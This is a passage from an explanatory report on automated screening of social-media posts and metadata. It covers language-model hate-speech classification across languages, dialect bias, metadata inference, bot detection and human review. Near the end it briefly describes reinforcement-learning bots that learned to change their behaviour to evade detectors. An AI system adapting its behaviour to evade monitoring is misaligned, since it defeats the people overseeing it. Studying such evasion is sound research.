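Agencies have their own reason to want context, because threats can look harmless without it. Of the Reddit comments that annotators called hateful in context, 34 per cent had looked neutral alone. In the cybercrime chats, a question about a "cheese pizza video" sounded innocent but referred to images of child sexual abuse. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* notes that most lone attackers record their grievances before they act, but usually indirectly. The man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 filled his manifesto with irony and in-jokes so that outsiders would misread it. A program that dismissed every apparent joke would spare people like Chambers, but it could also miss an attacker who writes like that.

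Supplying the missing context raises its own privacy problem under Nissenbaum's theory. Suppose that one of Sami Haddad's flagged posts about Gaza repeats a friend's angry sentence to argue with it. An analyst would need the friend's message to see this, but it may be visible only to the friend's followers, in which case GOST would not have collected it. A more intrusive program could collect the message and clear Sami, but it would also put his friend's words in a government file.

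## Do large language models judge messages better, and for whom?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could process Sami Haddad's flagged post together with the message he was answering and everything else on his public account, whereas most trained classifiers receive one post at a time. On difficult test posts in English and several other languages, recent language models separate hateful posts from harmless ones much better than an older trained classifier does, but they have barely improved on it in Arabic, Sami's first language.

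### An instruction instead of labels

A short instruction can define a category for a language model. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with an instruction of fewer than 200 words. It defined hate speech as language that promotes violence, or that attacks, abuses or threatens people because of characteristics such as race, religion or disability, and it listed typical forms, such as describing a group as insects. The model had to answer 1 for hate and 0 for anything merely offensive or political. Yue gave models four possible answers, including "hard to say". An official could rewrite such an instruction in a few minutes to search for "hostile attitudes", without labelling any posts to test it.

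A large model usually costs more than a small trained classifier but far less than a human reader. At one dollar per million words, a model could process 2,000 posts of 30 words each for six cents. An officer who spent ten seconds on each post would need about five and a half hours. An agency could therefore afford to have a model examine the whole account of every visa applicant, including the great majority whom officers would not have had time to check. Even if the model made fewer mistakes per person, it could produce more wrong flags in total because it would examine many more people.

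### What more text can and cannot add

Context helps a language model only if someone has collected it. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) gives the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats". An unknown adult who sends this to a 13-year-old may be grooming the child, while an older sister may be planning a surprise present. Even a very capable model could only guess which was happening unless its operator also supplied the earlier messages or said how the two people were related.

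In Sami's case, a model with access to all his public posts could connect his remark about bombing an airport at nine o'clock with the video game he had discussed the day before. It could not recover his friend's restricted message, their conversation over lunch, or the tone Sami would have used aloud.

When a message lacks the information needed to judge it, a model's answer can depend almost entirely on the instruction. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, asked three models to apply competing definitions of fake news to 600 single-sentence claims. The models could answer "indeterminate", because a definition might require facts about the news outlet that the claim did not contain. With five of the six instructions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 labelled nearly all the claims alike, but switching definitions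 changed 61 per cent of its labels on average. Its labels therefore depended far more on the definition than on the claims. An instruction that allows only "threat" or "no threat" would hide this problem, because the model could not report that evidence was missing.

Giving classifiers the previous message produced mostly small gains in earlier experiments. The larger tests described below used isolated posts, so they do not show how much a whole thread or account would help.

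### Harmless posts that look hateful

Sabadin and colleagues compared a keyword list, a trained toxicity classifier and three language models on hate-speech tests in eleven languages. The language models were "guard models", which developers train to screen requests to chatbots. The harmless test posts were deliberately difficult and included friendly swearing, such as "That's a great fucking idea", and objections that quoted hateful remarks. The hateful posts contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults, so a program could not recognise them by vocabulary alone.

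The table shows results for the classifier and the two larger language models. Each cell gives the share of harmless posts flagged, then the share of hateful posts missed.

| Language | Trained classifier | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52% / 42% | 26% / 9% | 61% / 1% |
| Spanish | 56% / 29% | 31% / 9% | 64% / 4% |
| Arabic | 44% / 52% | 29% / 63% | 69% / 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 58% / 19% | 20% / 77% | 57% / 40% |

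In English, Qwen3Guard made far fewer errors of both kinds than the classifier. In Arabic, it flagged fewer harmless posts but missed more hateful ones. PolyGuard caught almost all the hateful English posts but also flagged most of the harmless ones.

Sabadin and colleagues also measured, without using any threshold, how often each program gave a hateful post a higher score than a harmless one. Guessing would do so 50 per cent of the time. Qwen3Guard did so 84 per cent of the time in English, 59 per cent in Arabic and 54 per cent in Hindi written in Latin letters. The trained classifier reached only 52 per cent in English and 56 per cent in Arabic, but in Hindi it reached 64 per cent, higher than all three language models. On a comparable measure, individual native speakers scored 99 per cent in English, 86 per cent in Arabic and 92 per cent in Hindi, so the Arabic and Hindi posts were understandable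 to people.

One likely reason for the gap is that guard models learn other languages largely from machine translations of English examples, which may not include the expressions that people in Tunis or Delhi use. PolyGuard's training did cover both Arabic and Hindi, so a developer's list of supported languages is weak evidence of how well a model performs in them.

The test posts were artificial, and the guard models were not built for this task. Error rates on ordinary posts would be much lower, since few of them look like hate speech. Two of the three authors work for Tuteliq, an online-safety company, and argue for detecting harmful behaviour instead of harmful words. That is a reason to be cautious about their proposed solution, but other researchers can repeat the measurements because the test posts and models are public.

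### A day on Twitter

Tonneau and colleagues tested programs on samples of the 375 million public tweets posted on one day in September 2022. Native speakers labelled 540,000 of the tweets, and only 0.29 per cent were hateful, averaged across eight languages. GPT-5.1 could find a large share of the hateful tweets only by also flagging a great many harmless ones. All the programs tested did particularly poorly in non-European languages.

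Precision is low partly because hateful tweets are rare. A program that found 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of other tweets would have a precision of about 21 per cent. For violent hate speech, which made up 0.025 per cent of tweets, precision would be about 2 per cent.

The best trained classifiers had one practical advantage over GPT-5.1, which answered only 1 or 0. They gave each tweet a score, so they could rank tweets for human review. The 3.2 per cent of tweets with the highest scores included about half of all hateful tweets. A reviewer who read that group would find roughly one hateful tweet in 22, compared with one in 345 in a random sample. Many of the highest-scoring harmless tweets were rude, while others quoted hateful language or depended on context.

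OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may do better than GPT-5.1. But the base rate is the same for them, and a 2026 test in English would provide little evidence of how well they perform in Arabic.

### Different instructions, different flags

In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 3,000 tweets and the same definitions. On average, GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, labelled 39.8 per cent of the tweets as hate speech, while the newer GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6 per cent. If an agency replaced the first model with the second, its flags on these same tweets would fall from about 1,190 to about 560.

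Small changes in how the researchers presented the task also affected the results. They submitted the tweets singly or in groups of six, and sometimes asked the model to state its confidence. Grouping the tweets increased the share labelled as hate speech in three models and reduced it in the other four. A contractor might group posts to save money, and so change who gets flagged.

Repeating the same test would not reveal these problems. Agreement between repeated runs of the same model and set-up was typically 0.91, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement fell to 0.76 when the set-up changed, and was only 0.54 between the models and the majority of human annotators. The models' stated confidence was also a poor guide, because it predicted whether a model would repeat its answer better than it predicted whether people would agree with that answer.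 An analyst who sees "95% confident" beside a flag should not assume that 95% of such flags are right.

Task design also affects people's labels, but in this study the share of tweets that people labelled offensive or hateful varied only about half as much between versions of the task as the share that the models labelled that way.

Mamaev and colleagues separated the effect of a definition's wording from the effect of its meaning. They gave three recent models, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, competing definitions of six concepts, including terrorism, assassination and hate speech, and paraphrased some definitions without changing the rules. Paraphrasing changed between 1.4 and 22.2 per cent of labels, depending on the model and concept, while switching to a competing definition changed between 2.9 and 61 per cent. For every concept and model, switching definitions changed more labels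 than paraphrasing did.

This is partly encouraging, because it shows that the models were using the definitions and not just what they had learned about terrorism or hate in training. But it gives whoever writes the instruction a great deal of power. For assassination, excluding failed attempts from the definition changed between 19.5 and 29.2 per cent of the labels.

In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), models' answers generally varied less as the definitions became fuller, but they still changed when one definition covered implicit hate and another listed exceptions. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) found that telling small open models to answer as people with different personality types changed their hate-speech labels. An instruction that begins "You are a counterterrorism analyst" likewise assigns the model a role, so an agency should test whether removing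 it changes the labels given to the same posts.

### African American English

African American English is a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that trained classifiers associated features of the dialect with offensiveness. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet "offensive" if it was in the dialect. The training labels were part of the problem. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in.

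Language models can have a related bias. For *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (*Nature*, 2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave several models, including GPT-4, texts in African American English and in standard American English, and asked about the writers without mentioning race. The models associated African American English with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs, and were more likely to convict a hypothetical defendant who used it. When the researchers asked directly about Black people, the models' answers were much more favourable. An agency that tested a model only with direct questions about race could miss this bias.

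Hofmann's experiment is especially relevant when an agency asks about a person, such as whether someone has a "proclivity for violence". A model might rate a speaker of the dialect as more dangerous even if it interpreted every post correctly.

These results don't establish how current models perform. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that toxic-bert, an older trained classifier still in wide use, scored text in African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average than text in standard American English. In Sabadin and colleagues' English tests, the smallest language model flagged 52 per cent of harmless posts containing reclaimed slurs, though some posts with reclaimed slurs are in standard English. Neither study tested the newest commercial models on threats.

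An agency could try to reproduce Sap's remedy by telling the model which dialect a post is in. That might prevent a misunderstanding, but Hofmann's findings suggest it could also make prejudice worse. The agency would have to test the model on posts by speakers of the dialect, with and without the dialect label, and compare the errors.

### How equal accuracy can hide unequal errors

Suppose an agency tests a language model on 1,000 English posts and 1,000 posts in Tunisian Arabic. Each set contains 100 real threats.

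| Result | English | Tunisian Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Threats flagged | 59 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 9 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| False positive rate | 1% | 5% |
| Correct decisions | 950 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,000 |

The model is 95 per cent accurate in both languages, but it flags harmless Arabic posts five times as often as harmless English ones. Its overall accuracy is the same because it misses only five threats in Arabic, compared with 41 in English.

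The difference would matter more in real screening, where threats are much rarer. If the agency screened 100,000 posts in each language and 100 of them were threats, the model would wrongly flag 999 English posts and 4,995 Arabic ones. Sami's 2,000 posts would get about 100 wrong flags if he wrote them all in Arabic, compared with 20 if he wrote them all in English.

The agency could raise the threshold for Arabic until the false positive rates matched, but it would then miss more Arabic threats. That works only if the model can tell threats from harmless posts reasonably well. In Sabadin and colleagues' tests, PolyGuard flagged more harmless posts in Arabic than in any other language. It also missed more hateful posts in Arabic than in any other language except Hindi. Changing its threshold would reduce one of these errors but increase the other.

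Publishing only false positive rates could also mislead people. The keyword list in the same tests flagged no Hindi posts, harmless or not, because its Hindi words were in the Devanagari script and the posts were in Latin letters. Its false positive rate of zero would wrongly suggest that it treated Hindi speakers perfectly.

### Tips and interviews at ICE

ICE's use of language models is now partly public. DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in the department's AI inventory, states that ICE began using a tool from the software company Palantir on 2 May 2025. The tool uses commercially available language models to summarise tips submitted online and recommend a case category from a fixed list. This helps staff find urgent tips faster. The tips are not necessarily about social media, but the model is classifying them.

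The summary is in English whatever language the tip was in, and analysts see it before they read the details. They can click a button to translate the rest. If a model summarises "he'd kill for a cigarette" as a threat to kill, the tip could reach the wrong team before anyone checks the original. DHS has not published an error rate for the summaries or categories in this entry, so we cannot say how often such mistakes happen or whether they are more common in some languages.

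DHS classifies the tool as "not high-impact". High-impact tools must undergo testing before use and have a process for appeals, among other requirements. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), the department has exempted 46 active AI uses from the high-impact category even though federal rules presume they belong in it. For most of them, it argued that the output only supports a decision and is not the principal basis for it. This distinction is reasonable for a tool that only sorts incoming messages, but less convincing if the sorting determines which tips staff investigate at all.

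ICE also uses a translation tool, built with Microsoft's Azure service, in immigration interviews. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that ICE began using it in June 2025, but the public inventory did not list it as deployed until July 2026. DHS does rate this tool as high-impact. A mistranslation could put statements in an applicant's file that the applicant never made.

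### Intercepted conversations in Israel

The Israeli military made heavy use of commercial transcription and translation tools and OpenAI models after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, according to company data reviewed by Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) in *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*. The data did not identify the models. An Israeli intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that the military uses Microsoft's Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, which it can then check against its own targeting systems.

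Another officer had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic into Hebrew. The military says that someone who knows Arabic is supposed to check translations, and that its AI tools make intelligence more accurate. The officer's account is evidence that checks sometimes failed, but not of how often. Transcription can also introduce errors before translation. OpenAI has acknowledged that its Whisper program can produce text that nobody said, including violent language.

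The Israeli military has also been developing its own language model. *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* (+972 Magazine, March 2025) reports that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was training the model on intercepted Palestinian conversations. The article came from a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the project existed, and an officer who said he led it had described it in a public lecture. One source said the training material contained 100 billion words of Arabic.

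The officer explained that existing models could handle standard Arabic but not the spoken dialects, so everyday phone calls were useful for training even if they had no intelligence value. A model trained on these calls might misunderstand fewer Palestinians than a commercial one, but Unit 8200 could build it only by using the private conversations of people it did not suspect of anything.

How the military uses the model is less certain. The Guardian's *Israel/OPT* (2025) describes it as built, while +972 Magazine reports that it was still being trained in the second half of 2024 and that it was unclear whether the army had deployed it. Sources expected it to answer questions about particular people. The army declined to discuss specifics and said that professionals oversee its technology to ensure "maximum accuracy".

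Anonymous sources also said the army was already using smaller language models in the West Bank. Two said these models helped identify Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. Another said the army had used language models to predict who might throw stones. No published test shows how often the predictions were right.

Intelligence sources told the magazine that the most pressing problem in the West Bank was the number of arrests the tools made possible, not necessarily the tools' accuracy. Commanders who know no Arabic can now search translated conversations and choose suspects from a growing list. One source said the reason for the arrests was sometimes just "a division commander who wants 100 arrests per month".

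## What does metadata reveal about a person, and where does it mislead?

Phone records can show that someone probably has a heart condition, and a few numbers from a Twitter profile can pick out one account among 10,000. Yet metadata is a poor guide to what people intend to do. Verhelst and colleagues warn that metadata exposes far more than its defenders admit, but they also doubt that machine learning on bulk data will find terrorists before they attack.

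Metadata can both reveal and mislead because identifying someone, learning private facts about them and working out their intentions are different tasks. A program identifies a person by matching new records to old ones from the same source. Inferring a trait means working out a lasting fact about the person, such as an illness, a religion or a home city. Inferring a purpose means working out why they made a call, followed an account or took a journey. Metadata is often very good for identifying people and fairly good for inferring some traits, but it is weak evidence of purpose because people with quite different reasons can leave the same records.

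### Recognising an account

In *You Are Your Metadata*, Perez, Musolesi and Stringhini (2018) tested whether a program could tell which account had posted a tweet without reading the tweet. They took 200 tweets per account from late 2015 and early 2016, trained the program on 70 per cent of them and tested it on the rest.

The researchers' best program chose the right account out of 10,000 for 96.7 per cent of tweets, compared with 0.01 per cent for guessing. But it relied on the day, minute and second at which the user had opened the account. Twitter attached this time to every tweet and it never changed, so it worked somewhat like a serial number. More impressively, a random forest that used only the numbers of followers, accounts followed and favourites was right 94.4 per cent of the time. Rounding the numbers offered little protection. In groups of 1,000 accounts, accuracy stayed above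 95 per cent even after the researchers rounded 60 per cent of the training values, turning 1,592 into 1,600, for example.

These figures would be lower in many real searches. Perez and colleagues divided the tweets at random, so the program could often compare a test tweet with one from the same week, when the account had nearly the same number of followers. Accuracy also fell as the number of candidates grew. With ten tweets per account and only the follower and following counts, a simpler program was right 94 per cent of the time among 10 accounts, 48 per cent among 10,000 and 28 per cent among 100,000.

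The test also guaranteed that the right account was among the candidates. An agency looking for the owner of an anonymous account may not have that person in its files, and a program built like this one would name somebody anyway. Recognising an account is also different from recognising its owner. If Sami Haddad opened a second account, it would have a new creation time and few followers, so these features would do little to help the program connect it with the first.

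### Inferring traits from phone records

In *Evaluating the Privacy Properties of Telephone Metadata* (2016), Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell of Stanford University studied what phone records reveal. More than 800 volunteers installed an app that collected the numbers, times and lengths of their calls and texts. The volunteers supplied records of more than 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts, according to *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (Stanford News, 2016). The app also collected information from the volunteers' Facebook accounts, which the researchers could use to check some of their inferences.

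Chicago Policy Review's *Metadata* (2016) reports that researchers could put a name to 82 per cent of phone numbers using free online directories, Google searches and one commercial database. To guess where a volunteer lived, they located the businesses in the person's call records and took the middle of the largest cluster. This city matched the one on Facebook for 57 per cent of participants. That is far better than picking an American city at random, but an officer who relied on it would often look in the wrong city.

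*Metaphone: The Sensitivity of Telephone Metadata* (Mutchler, 2014), an earlier report on the project, gives more detail on 546 participants. Over a few months, 57 per cent had at least one call with a health service, 10 per cent with a legal service and 8 per cent with a religious organisation. The researchers assumed that people belonged to the religion whose organisations they called most, a rule that would misclassify any atheist who had phoned a church. They could test the rule on only 15 people, and it was right about 11. With so few people, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 92 per cent.

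The report describes five participants whose calls formed a striking pattern. One had spoken at length with cardiologists and made short calls to a reporting line for a heart monitor. Another had repeatedly phoned a shop specialising in AR rifles and a manufacturer of them. Public sources confirmed the first person's heart condition and the second person's rifle. The researchers did not contact the other three because the topics were too sensitive, so the obvious guesses about them remain unconfirmed.

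Within three weeks, one of the three had called a home improvement store, locksmiths, a hydroponics dealer and a head shop, which sells smoking equipment. These calls look like those of someone setting up a room to grow cannabis, but the caller could also be a smoker who has just moved house and wants to grow tomatoes indoors.

### Different lives, similar records

The heart condition was easier to infer because hardly anyone without a heart problem needs to call the reporting line for a heart monitor. No comparable number identifies people planning an attack. They may phone a gun shop, but so do hunters and collectors, so the call alone doesn't show what the caller intends. Intentions can also change within a week, while someone with a chronic illness may call the same clinic for years.

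Some people have good reasons for the contacts and journeys that an agency finds suspicious. A reporter may phone members of an armed group to arrange an interview, and an aid worker may phone them to get food through a checkpoint. A researcher may follow all the group's accounts to study its propaganda. A lawyer might call a detained member's family late at night, and a member's sister might call him every day without knowing what he does. In one known case, SKYNET gave a high score to an Al Jazeera bureau chief.

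An agency could quickly clear many of the reporters and lawyers by checking their occupations. The sister would be harder to clear, since no employer or professional register can confirm why she calls her brother.

### Suspended accounts as examples of extremists

Ferrara, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting online extremism, content adopters, and interaction reciprocity*, tried to detect supporters of the Islamic State (ISIS) on Twitter without analysing the wording of their tweets. Of the 52 features they used, 18 described the account and its activity, such as the number of followers and the average number of hashtags, and 14 measured the timing of posts. The other 20 measured how many followers and friends the users who retweeted or mentioned an account had, and how widely others' tweets had spread.

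The examples of extremists were 25,538 accounts that Twitter had suspended between January and June 2015. Volunteers with expertise in Arabic had reported them as pro-ISIS, and Twitter's staff had checked the reports. For comparison, the researchers randomly chose 25,000 accounts that followed ISIS accounts and called them "regular users".

A random forest identified 89 per cent of the suspended accounts, and 86 per cent of the accounts it flagged were suspended ones. When the researchers trained it on earlier months and tested it on later ones, its AUC ranged from 0.79 to 0.94. AUC is the chance that the model gives a random suspended account a higher score than a random regular one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

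However, the label shows only that volunteers noticed an account and Twitter agreed to suspend it, not that the owner was planning violence. Some of the followers may have supported ISIS without anyone reporting them, and others may have been journalists or researchers.

The suspensions may also have affected the features. The number of tweets was the most useful feature for detecting extremists, but an account stops posting when Twitter suspends it. Ferrara and colleagues collected an average of 133 tweets from each suspended account and nearly 1,170 from each regular one, so the program may have been partly detecting the suspensions. The researchers suggest that extremists are unusually active, which could still be true of how often they post.

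The random forest's flags would be much less reliable in a general population. Judging by the published figures, it wrongly flagged about 15 per cent of the regular accounts. If one account in 10,000 belonged to an ISIS supporter and the error rates stayed the same, only about one flag in 1,700 would be right. The error rates might also change, because the researchers compared the suspended accounts only with followers of ISIS accounts. Their test doesn't show how the random forest would score a teenager who follows no ISIS accounts but posts dozens of football hashtags a day.

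In another of their forecasts, AUC was a poor guide to precision. The program had to predict which regular users would retweet something from an ISIS account. After training on January to May, it had an AUC of 0.80 for June, but only 7 per cent of its flags were right. After training on January alone, it had an AUC of just 0.57 for February to June, yet 43 per cent of its flags were right. Precision was probably lower in the first test because far fewer people retweeted ISIS in June alone than in the five months from February to June.

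*Finding Online Extremists in Social Networks* (2016) proposes flagging accounts before they have posted anything. This makes some sense, because suspended users often return with new accounts that can be recognized by their resemblance to the old ones. For someone who has never had an account before, though, the program has little data except the profile and connections.

### Guilt by association

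Suppose an agency has listed four members of a violent group, A, B, C and D. For security, A talks only to B, B also talks to C, and C also talks to D. A fifth member, whom the agency hasn't discovered, talks only to D. The agency searches phone records for other people connected to the four.

| Phone that is not on the list | Suspects it has contact with | All its contacts | Suspects as a share of contacts |
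|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza restaurant | A, B, C, D | 2,000 | 0.2% |
| Lawyer | A, B, D | 150 | 2% |
| Reporter | B, C | 400 | 0.5% |
| Fifth member | D | 10 | 10% |
| A's sister | A | 8 | 12.5% |

If the agency flags every phone in contact with at least two suspects, it flags the restaurant, the lawyer and the reporter but misses the fifth member. If one suspect is enough, it flags all five phones. Ranking the phones by the share of their contacts who are suspects puts the restaurant, reporter and lawyer at the bottom. But A's sister calls so few people that she ranks above the fifth member, so no threshold on either measure picks out the fifth member alone.

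If the agency follows contacts one step further, the restaurant also links its other customers to the suspect, since they are two calls away. Mutchler (2013), in *MetaPhone: The NSA Three-Hop*, found the same effect in the phone project's early data. Only one pair among the hundreds of participants had called each other. But 17.5 per cent were connected through a single number, T-Mobile's voicemail service, and more than 90 per cent were connected once the researchers included all the numbers that participants shared. Skype calls and telephone spam also linked strangers.

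At that time, the NSA could follow contacts up to three steps, or "hops", from a suspect's number. It was allowed to ignore very common numbers but apparently did not have to. The government later reduced the limit to two hops. According to Chicago Policy Review, the Stanford researchers estimated that one number could still give the NSA access to the records of about 25,000 people, even with nationwide hubs such as voicemail removed. People within reach are not necessarily flagged, and analysts need not examine all 25,000. Still, two people may appear connected on a chart only because they both called the same company.

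Mayer acknowledged to PBS that the volunteers were not a representative sample, but argued that the underlying causes did not depend on who took part. *Detrimental Network Effects in Privacy* (2018) later confirmed with large-scale phone data that hubs extend the reach of this kind of surveillance. But it also found that a second hop reaches fewer new people when a person's contacts call one another, because it leads back to many of the same people.

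Links between social-media accounts also don't distinguish support from hostility. In one test, Ferrara and colleagues tried to predict which regular users would reply when an ISIS account contacted them. A user who replied with an insult counted as having interacted with extremists, just like one who replied with praise.

### Bot detection as a public test

Outsiders can rarely check whom an intelligence agency has flagged, but they can check programs that look for bots, which are accounts run by software. Anyone can examine a public account that a program has flagged and judge whether a person seems to be running it.

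Botometer is the bot-detection tool that social scientists have used most. It is a random forest with more than 1,000 features, including the account's age, how often it posts, who retweets it and some measures of language. It scores each account from 0 to 1, and researchers often choose their own threshold for calling an account a bot.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, ran Botometer every day for three months on 4,134 accounts. Just under half were clear cases, either members of the US Congress and the German parliament or bots, most of which described themselves as bots. The rest came from a collection of humans and bots that Botometer's developers had labelled and used to train it. The researchers calculated that if bots made up 15 per cent of accounts and the threshold were 0.76, as in an earlier study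 of German politics, 41 per cent of the flagged accounts would belong to humans and the tool would miss about 80 per cent of the bots. At these rates, it would wrongly flag only about 2.4 per cent of the humans.

The results were worse for the German politicians. When the researchers combined them with the mostly English-language bots, 76 per cent of the accounts Botometer flagged belonged to humans. Botometer's developers replied that some of the politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 that the tool had wrongly flagged and found automation in one, whose owner had set her Facebook posts to also appear on Twitter. Most of the others had been inactive. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser acknowledged that a new version of Botometer performed better overall, but said it still had too little training data in languages other than English. They thought the tool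 could be useful if researchers checked its results by hand.

Gallwitz and Kreil judged Botometer much more harshly in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022). In tests from May 2019, Botometer wrongly flagged 12 per cent of Nobel laureates, 17.7 per cent of Reuters journalists and 21.9 per cent of UN Women staff. In April 2018 it had flagged 47 per cent of the members of Congress on Twitter, but a year later it flagged only 0.4 per cent. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that the developers had meanwhile added these politicians to the training data as examples of humans. If so, the tool's good results for American politicians in the 2020 study are weak evidence of its accuracy for anyone else.

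They also point out that the 15 per cent estimate came from an earlier version of Botometer and nobody had checked it by hand. If only 5 per cent of accounts were bots, then at the error rates from the 2020 study, about 70 per cent of flagged accounts would belong to humans.

Gallwitz and Kreil applied the tool to 521,991 followers of German political parties, and it scored 51.8 per cent of them above 0.76. They closely examined each account in a sample of 109 of these flagged accounts and found no social bots, meaning automated accounts that pose as people to influence opinion. They may have missed some well-disguised ones, but if they could recognise social bots, finding none in 109 suggests that fewer than 3 per cent of the flagged accounts were social bots.

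Many bot-detection tools had seemed nearly perfect on the datasets that researchers use for testing. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays and Schutzman, 2023) showed that simple rules, made up of a few yes-or-no questions about an account, did almost as well on most of those datasets. The rules could separate bots from human accounts because of how the accounts had been collected and labelled, and the tools did poorly on other datasets. A classifier trained on suspended accounts could fail in the same way.

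More recent detectors have not solved the problem. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on data from a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network, where the researchers knew which accounts were bots. The bots had learned to change their behaviour to avoid detection. About half of the accounts in the comparison were bots, so flagging accounts at random would have given a precision of about 0.51. The detectors, which included metadata-based classifiers and language models, had precisions between 0.35 and 0.56, and one flagged every account.

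Some researchers now count an account as a bot only if two programs agree. *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (2026) requires both Botometer and at least one other model to flag the account, and allows a third label, "unknown". As with staged searches, this helps only if the programs make different mistakes. In La Gatta and colleagues' experiment, two detectors agreed on 95 per cent of accounts, but only because both tended to call everything a bot.

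Retraining on accounts from the experiment itself raised the precision of one metadata-based detector from 0.49 to 0.74 but barely changed another. La Gatta and colleagues could retrain the detectors because they knew which accounts were bots, whereas an agency looking for future attackers has few confirmed cases to learn from.

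## Does human review catch the errors?

Agencies mainly respond to the risk of error by saying that a person checks the results and that the output is never the sole basis for a decision. DHS says this of CBP's social-media tool. A DHS-wide directive covered by FedScoop forbids staff to rely on AI output alone when they take enforcement action. European law also requires human review of some automated decisions.

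DHS has used the promise of human review to exempt tools from other safeguards. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* examined the department's December 2024 inventory of AI tools. In many cases, DHS appeared to have decided that a tool did not affect anyone's rights because a human reviewed its output. One example was a CBP system that distinguishes people from animals and vehicles at the border, even though its purpose is to help agents find and detain people. These tools did not have to meet the government's minimum risk-management rules, so the reviewer may be the only safeguard. CBP's social-media tool is not in this group, but DHS lists its operator training, ongoing monitoring and independent review as still in progress.

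### What a reviewer needs

If Sami Haddad's remark about bombing an airport in a video game reaches an officer, the officer needs enough time to look at Haddad's other posts, access to the original Arabic and the surrounding conversation, and the authority to close the file to correct the mistake. In the Robin Hood Airport case, a manager judged the threat not credible but had to pass it on. In the "good morning" case, no Arabic speaker read the caption until the police had made an arrest.

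Asking Sami what he meant may be the quickest way to find out, but some officers cannot freely do so. US Citizenship and Immigration Services has a tool, Asylum Text Analytics, that flags asylum applications for extra scrutiny. The agency's officers need special authorisation before they raise the tool's findings in an interview, according to Mackler (2026), in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*.

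An officer also needs to know how often the flags are wrong. If 99 flags in 100 are mistaken, it makes sense to assume at first that Sami is harmless. An officer who has heard only that the software is "99 per cent accurate" will probably assume the opposite. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a further power, to report patterns of error to the people who can fix the system. Without it, an officer who notices that one video game keeps causing flags can only dismiss them one at a time.

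### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency of human reviewers to defer to a machine's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias causes, following wrong advice and overlooking problems the machine did not point out. Researchers can measure the first kind by asking people for a judgement, showing them the machine's answer, and counting how often they abandon a correct judgement for a wrong one.

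Experts also follow wrong automated advice. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI. The suggestion was deliberately wrong for 12 of the 40 cases. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of cases correctly when the advice was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Part of the gap comes from the help that correct advice gave, but even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the cases with wrong advice.

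Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found a much smaller effect in a task closer to security work. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education to say whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants had seven or ten seconds to compare its wings and tail with a guide. They gave an answer, received advice from an "AI" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. About half of the advice was wrong, so these shares roughly double if we count only the trials with wrong AI advice.

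Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference. Another explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds they were right 77 per cent of the time, while the public were right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer. On either explanation, a reviewer who can do the task unaided is harder to mislead. For Sami's posts, that reviewer would need to read Tunisian Arabic and know the games he plays.

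The cadets also took information about reliability into account. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. Members of the public made almost no distinction between the two. An agency that tells trained reviewers how its software performed in tests therefore has some reason to expect them to act on that information.

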